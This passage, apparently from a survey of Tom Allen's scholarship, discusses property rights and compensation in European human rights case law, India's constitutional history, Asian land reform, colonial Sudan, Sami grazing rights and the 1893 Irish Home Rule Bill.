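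The exception for economic reform has proved less useful. In *Scordino v Italy* (2006), the government had paid about half the market value for expropriated land and defended this as an urgent measure to stabilise public finances. The court held that the reason for paying less must come from the particular scheme or the owner's circumstances, not from general financial conditions. A state can have more success by promising full value and controlling the valuation. When Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, it promised shareholders the value of their shares but told the valuer to assume that the bank was in administration and would receive no exceptional public support. The valuer decided that the shares were worth nothing, and in 2009 the Court of Appeal held that the assumptions were within the government's discretion.

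### Property taken by earlier regimes

The fall of communism raised the question of restitution, which means returning property that an earlier regime took or paying compensation for it. Durham University lists a 2005 article by Allen on transitional justice in the *Stellenbosch Law Review*. His longest study of the subject appeared in 2007.

In *Restitution and Transitional Justice in the European Court of Human Rights* (2007), Allen found that, with some exceptions, the court had not supported restitution. Part of the difficulty is that both sides can appeal to the rule of law. A family that lost a house in 1950 can say the taking was illegal, while a family that bought it in 1980 can say the law should protect its title. Allen also thinks the court implicitly trusts new legal institutions, including itself, to prevent the past from recurring, and so sees no need to hear old grievances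 again. He returned to the subject with his Durham colleague Benedict Douglas in the chapter *Property Restitution* (2011), which Durham lists under the less neutral title *Closing the Door on Restitution*.

Allen also found that, while judges normally let states adjust property titles in pursuit of social justice, many in these cases doubted that this applied after a change of regime and gave governments much less freedom. *Jahn v Germany*, which Allen analysed in 2010, shows how far judges could disagree about this.

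The applicants in *Jahn* held land in East Germany that they should have returned to a state pool because they did not occupy it for their own use. Many people in the same position returned their land, but the applicants did not, and the authorities failed to make them. Shortly before the regime ended, a new law unintentionally made the applicants full owners, which left them better off than the people who had obeyed. After reunification, Germany took the applicants' land without compensation.

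Germany's Constitutional Court upheld this. It said the legislature could close a "hidden loophole" in the interests of socially fair ownership, and that the applicants could not have expected to keep the land. Seven judges of the Strasbourg court unanimously disagreed. They refused to consider whether the ownership was "illegitimate", which they called an eminently political concept, because the applicants had acquired legal title. Germany took the case to the Grand Chamber, the court's largest panel, which decided by eleven votes to six that there had been no violation. It held that the applicants had received a windfall and that social justice could justify paying them nothing. Two judges sat on both panels, so counting each judge once, the Strasbourg judges split eleven to eleven.

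Allen treats the result as support for the social democratic reading, but with some caution, because Germany was correcting an accident of the transition rather than redistributing wealth.

The court was less accommodating in *Urbárska v Slovakia* (2007). Under communism, landowners had lost the use of fields that the state later gave to allotment gardeners. A later law let the gardeners buy the land and compensated the owners based on the land's condition before they lost it. The government argued that the gardeners and public investment had created most of the increase in value, an argument close to the one that had succeeded in *James*. The court found a violation, saying that allotment gardeners were not generally a vulnerable group. Allen replies that nobody had claimed they were, since the government's case was that the owners had not earned the increase. The tenants in *James* did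 not have to be poor either.

### Controlled rents and a listed building

The court's rulings on rent control have followed a similar course. In *Mellacher v Austria* (1989), it upheld limits so strict that, according to the dissenting judges, the monthly rent would buy a simple meal for two in a cheap restaurant. In *Hutten-Czapska v Poland* (2006), it ruled against Polish laws that kept rents well below the cost of maintenance, and referred to a landlord's entitlement to "derive profit" from property. Allen points out that the court never defined profit. He also suggests that it may mainly have wanted to support Poland's Constitutional Court, which had repeatedly declared the rent laws unconstitutional, only for the legislature to make minor changes. But the Strasbourg court then used the same language about profit in cases from Malta, where there was no transition from communism and the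 rents seemed to cover the landlords' running costs.

Allen's last example is *Kozacioğlu v Turkey* (2009), about a building that the state had listed as a cultural asset and then expropriated. Turkish law valued the land at its market price and the building at the cost of constructing a similar one, less 50% for depreciation. It excluded any value from the building's architecture or history, on the ground that heritage belonged to the nation. The valuers had nevertheless estimated the value of these features, but the Turkish Court of Cassation refused to allow the owner that amount.

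The Grand Chamber accepted that protecting heritage could justify paying less than market value. It still found a violation, because the rules lowered the price because the building was old but gave the owner nothing for the features that came with age. It said compensation should have taken those features into account to a reasonable degree. Judge Maruste dissented because the owner had looked after the building but had not created its heritage value. Allen agrees with him and complains that the majority never addressed Turkey's claim that this value was public.

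But the majority's concern about depreciation seems fair, because owners of listed buildings often have heavy maintenance costs. Allen accepts that the rigid deduction might have been challengeable. A judgment on that point alone could have given the owner more money without deciding who owned the heritage value.

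## Land, empire and Parliament, 2012 to 2026

After 2011 Allen wrote less about the Strasbourg court and more about land, often in countries Britain had once ruled. Durham also lists a 2012 chapter on cultural property and a 2012 article on the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, both outside this theme.

*The Right to Property* (2014), Allen's chapter on Asian constitutions, returned to the contrast he had drawn between liberals and social democrats in post-war Europe. He thought liberalism had an obvious appeal for people in Asia who wanted to challenge colonial rule, feudal landholding or caste. But landownership in many Asian countries was very unequal, and a strong right to property could protect that inequality. India had struggled with this problem since independence.

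### India repeals the right to property

In *The Revival of the Right to Property in India* (2015), Allen describes three camps in the assembly that wrote India's constitution. Liberals wanted full compensation for every owner. Socialists thought a right to property should only keep officials within their statutory powers. The largest group, which included most leaders of the Congress party, wanted a planned economy with some room for private capital.

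The assembly settled on Article 31, which required any law that took property to fix the compensation or set the principles for calculating it, but seemed to leave the amount to the legislature. The Prime Minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, told the assembly that judges would step in only against a gross abuse. He accepted that owners should get full compensation when the state took land for a small project, but not for a large social reform. He could not see how to separate the two, so he argued for discretion in every case.

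The Supreme Court nevertheless insisted on full compensation, and Parliament repeatedly amended the constitution to overrule it. In *Golak Nath* (1967), the court held that Parliament could not restrict the right to property any further. In *Kesavananda* (1973), it held that Parliament could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure", but a slim majority thought the right to property was not part of that structure, so Parliament could repeal the right.

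The Forty-Fourth Amendment of 1978 replaced the guarantee of compensation with Article 300A, which requires only that the state have the authority of a law to deprive anyone of property. Because Article 300A is not in the chapter on fundamental rights, owners could no longer take a property claim directly to the Supreme Court. Most lawyers assumed that owners also could not challenge a statute merely because it paid too little. The law minister, Shanti Bhushan, argued that in a poor country where few people owned property, property rights should not restrict the people's elected representatives. When asked about small owners, he said democracy would protect them.

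Allen thinks this conflict mattered less to the poor than it seemed to. By 1960 India had largely abolished the zamindars, landlords whose estates originated in British tax collection. After that, upper-caste landowners and richer peasants used their hold on local politics to block further redistribution, and Congress, which needed their votes, seldom pushed for it.

### The judges bring it back

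Owners' lawyers tried two arguments, one of which relied on other fundamental rights. In *Maneka Gandhi* (1978), the Supreme Court held that any law depriving a person of liberty must be fair, just and reasonable. Justice Bhagwati added that the right to equality ruled out any arbitrary state action. An owner could therefore argue that very low compensation was arbitrary.

The constitutional scholar H.M. Seervai made the other argument. The constitution lists the "acquisition and requisitioning of property" among the subjects on which legislatures may pass laws. Seervai argued that this was the power of eminent domain, which by its nature required a public purpose and compensation. A statute that provided no compensation would then fall outside the legislature's power, so the state would be taking the property without the authority of law, contrary to Article 300A. Another leading scholar,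 Durga Das Basu, called this "an astounding proposition", since the text no longer mentioned compensation.

Until the mid-1990s the Supreme Court avoided endorsing either argument, and some of its judges had little sympathy for owners. In *Bhim Singh*, decided under the old law, owners challenged a cap of 200,000 rupees (then about US$25,000) on compensation for land. Justice Iyer thought judges should not investigate the amount unless the state paid "a farthing for a fortune", and he did not accept that this sum was a farthing in a country with so much poverty. In *Olga Tellis* (1985), the court held that Bombay could not simply evict pavement dwellers, because the right to life covered their livelihood. The judgment only delayed the evictions, but Allen sees something of the social democratic view in it, because it protected people's access to space they did not own.

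After a currency crisis in 1991, India moved faster towards free markets, and the court soon became friendlier to owners. In *Jilubhai* (1995), it treated Article 300A as granting the power of eminent domain, as Seervai's argument required, but called the idea that the article included a duty to compensate "untenable". The same year, in *Ananthi Ammal*, it struck down a rule that let the state pay compensation in instalments. Several judgments from 2005 onwards held that the state must pay reasonable compensation, but most came from two-judge benches, with S.B. Sinha writing each time.

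In *K.T. Plantation* (2011), a bench of five judges confirmed the change. They acknowledged that Article 300A does not mention compensation, but held that courts could infer it. A law taking property had to be "just, fair and reasonable", though if it pursued social justice, compensation might be less than full value, or possibly nothing. This is close to what the Strasbourg court had said in *James* and *Lithgow*. Allen complains that the judges took such a large step with virtually no analysis. They cited Grotius, Locke and Blackstone and referred to foreign constitutions, though they noted that some countries have no right to property that a court can enforce.

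Allen may go too far in concluding that India's right to property is now at least as strong as it ever was. In his account, the Supreme Court struck down only one measure after 1978 as substantively unfair to owners, the rule on instalments, and it relied on the right to equality, not on Article 300A. Owners also haven't regained the direct route to the Supreme Court. His more modest claim, that the right is stronger than it was just before the repeal, is easier to accept.

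He also asks why the judges wanted a separate right to property when they could have used the rights to equality and liberty. A separate right may have a tactical advantage, because the constitution protects some land reform laws from challenges based on fundamental rights, but perhaps not from challenges based on Article 300A. But Allen thinks the main reason was symbolic, because generations of judges had believed that property marks out an area of personal freedom and deserves recognition for that reason.

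The revived right to property has mostly interested large owners. *K.T. Plantation* and two important earlier cases concerned limits on the size of estates, and none of the cases behind the revival involved poor people losing land to developers. The right does little for people whose homes stand on land they don't own. In *Almitra Patel* (2000), the Supreme Court ordered slum clearances in Delhi without first requiring guarantees of adequate new housing, and compared giving an illegal occupier another site to rewarding a pickpocket.

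In 2013, Parliament passed an Act that extended rehabilitation to affected families who owned no land. The Act also raised compensation and required 80% of affected families to consent before the state could take land for a private company. Allen thought these measures significant, but feared that companies would pressure occupiers to consent.

### The price of redistribution

The cost of compensation can decide whether land reform happens. In *Constitutional Law, Social Justice and the Redistribution of Land* (2016), Allen compares how India, the Philippines, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea used compulsory acquisition to redistribute farmland after the Second World War. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea based compensation on rents or crop yields, so they usually paid much less than the market price, and they carried out the most thorough reforms in non-socialist Asia. Courts in India and the Philippines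 generally insisted on full compensation, and both countries still have very unequal landownership.

The comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to compensation. Allen points out that the United States backed redistribution in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea because it feared that landless peasants would support communist revolts, but favoured military action against the rebels in the Philippines. Still, the Philippines shows how price alone can defeat a reform. Under American rule, the government there bought land from the Catholic Church to redistribute it. It then tried to recover the cost by selling the land at prices that most tenant farmers could not pay, so the land went to a new set of large owners.

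Allen also concludes that the colonial constitutions of India and the Philippines protected the special status of a small class of landowners. In 1934 a British parliamentary committee rejected Indian demands for a bill of rights but recommended a right to property, to calm landowners whose claims were under attack.

### Registers and reindeer

Colonial governments also shaped property by deciding whose ownership to record. *The Purposes of Land Settlement in the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan, 1898-1914* (2017) is about "land settlement", which in Sudan meant surveying plots and registering their existing owners. The British-led government considered this one of its most important tasks, but it had registered only about 1% of the land when it gave up in the 1920s.

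Allen argues that the project appealed to officials partly because a modern colonial state was supposed to produce maps and registers. Surveyors in the Gezira region put up an iron pole or beacon at every minute of latitude and longitude. Many Sudanese saw less point in the project. One British officer reported that residents would not take the process seriously until he threatened them with eviction. Another found that neighbours from the same extended family regularly moved their boundaries to suit the family's needs without bothering to tell the registry.

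Sudanese farming depended heavily on slave labour. A few officials wanted to use land settlement to give peasants rights and help end slavery, but most were indifferent. The government had decided not to try to abolish slavery because it feared that abolition would harm the harvest and its alliances with leading landowners. The way it settled land titles ultimately favoured the elite.

In *Norwegian Law and the Swedish Sami* (2023), Allen and Jan Mikael Lundmark wrote about the Sami, an indigenous people whose traditional territory crosses the border between Norway and Sweden. A treaty of 1751 let them keep crossing the border with their reindeer. In 1968 Norway's Supreme Court confirmed that Saarivuoma, a Sami village in Sweden, had grazing rights over an area in Norway. After a new treaty in 1972, Norway gave part of that area to a Norwegian Sami village, and Saarivuoma eventually went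 back to court.

Four of the five Supreme Court judges held that Saarivuoma's rights still existed, but they disagreed about compensation. Two refused it because Norway had only controlled the use of the village's property, much as a council does when it bans building on a farm. The other two would have awarded damages, but only for losses since 2015. Allen and Lundmark doubt that the first two could rely on the rule about controls, because it normally covers only lawful restrictions.

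They also object more broadly to what they call a paternalistic model, in which the state weighs the interests of indigenous people against other public goals. They prefer a model based on rights, which they find closer to recent Canadian law, because the holder of a right can choose when to use it and when to negotiate. Under this model, a government may still limit the Sami's rights, but it cannot assume that they share its view of how to manage the land.

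### An American clause in an Irish bill

The Sami went to court to enforce their rights, but British governments long preferred to keep courts out of such disputes, even when they worried about what a colonial legislature might do to property. They relied instead on governors and ministers, who could block a law. The Irish Home Rule Bill of 1893 was an exception, which Allen discusses in *Constitutional Rights in the Irish Home Rule Bill of 1893* (2018).

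Home rule meant giving Ireland its own legislature within the United Kingdom. Many Protestants feared that a Catholic majority would use it to undo the confiscations of Catholic land that followed the seventeenth-century civil war. In 1870 Isaac Butt's Home Government Association tried to reassure them by offering constitutional guarantees for religion and property. Butt did not think the guarantees were necessary, but hoped they would win people over.

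The idea nearly failed at a conference in 1873. Butt had linked it to an old oath that required Catholics to defend the existing settlement of property before they could vote. Canon McDermott called the proposal "degrading" because it implied that an Irish parliament might become a den of thieves. Butt rescued it by pointing to similar provisions in America. If Washington and Jefferson had accepted such limits, he said, Irishmen need not feel humiliated by them.

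Charles Parnell, who later led the Irish Parliamentary Party, left any such clause out of his own proposed constitution in 1885. The Prime Minister, William Gladstone, included specific guarantees, mainly on religion and education, in his first home rule bill in 1886, which the Commons defeated. His second bill, in 1893, went much further, barring the Irish legislature from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, from denying anyone equal protection of the laws, and from taking private property without just compensation. Gladstone's government took the wording from the United States Constitution.

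Allen finds no evidence that landowners or unionists, who opposed home rule, had asked for this. The government hoped the clause would weaken their resistance, but they attacked it as a hollow promise that judges would mishandle. Members of the Irish Parliamentary Party didn't speak for it either, because they thought the legislature would protect individual freedom. The Commons spent nine days in committee on the clause, compared with four on the whole Human Rights Bill in 1998. It passed the home rule bill with one minor change to the clause, but the Lords rejected the bill by an overwhelming majority.

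The clause would have bound only the Irish legislature. Westminster could still have taken Irish land without paying, and some of its existing laws might have failed a similar test. The constitutional lawyer A.V. Dicey had written in the 1880s that the Irish Land Act would be void if English courts enforced anything like the American ban on laws impairing contracts.

Allen's 2000 book traced Commonwealth property clauses from the Government of Ireland Act 1920. His 2018 article starts the Irish history fifty years earlier, although he finds no sign that the 1893 clause influenced the 1920 Act.

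### What members of Parliament mean by "unconstitutional"

By the 2010s some senior British judges wanted to rely more on constitutional rights in the common law and less on the Human Rights Act. According to a University of Cambridge notice, this was the background to *Common Law Constitutional Rights*, a collection edited by Mark Elliott and Kirsty Hughes. Allen wrote the chapter *A Constitutional Right to Property?* (2020) for it. Conor Gearty recommended all the chapters in his review of the collection for the *Modern Law Review*.

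Allen (2025) studies arguments about property in Parliament rather than in the courts. Members of Parliament often object that a bill affecting property is unconstitutional, although Parliament can still pass it. In the book, Allen asks what they mean, what makes such an argument good in a country without a written constitution, and whether these arguments affect the laws Parliament passes.

Calling a law "unconstitutional" can have a meaning even when no court can enforce the claim. Sir John A. Macdonald, Canada's first prime minister, said his government would act against "unconstitutional" provincial laws, by which he meant laws contrary to the fundamental law of England. Ministers, not judges, would decide which laws were unconstitutional. Similarly, a member at Westminster who calls a bill unconstitutional may mean that it breaks a standard Parliament ought to follow.

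After two chapters on these standards and on how Parliament deals with rights, the book has chapters on the expropriation of land, nationalisation, regulation and retrospection. Retrospection is when a new law changes the legal effect of things people have already done, for example by taxing a past transaction. The book covers debates from the Middle Ages to recent years, and also considers the main parties' election manifestos.

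Hart published the book in January 2025, and its parent company, Bloomsbury, scheduled a paperback for 2 July 2026. Law journals do not appear to have reviewed it yet.

The Irish debates suggest one difficulty with using speeches as evidence. Butt offered guarantees that he thought nobody needed, and unionists attacked a clause that would have protected their own land, because they opposed the whole bill. Members who call a tax or a nationalisation unconstitutional may likewise just want to defeat it. The evidence for a constitutional right would be stronger if governments with the votes to take property cheaply had paid more because members thought the constitution required it.
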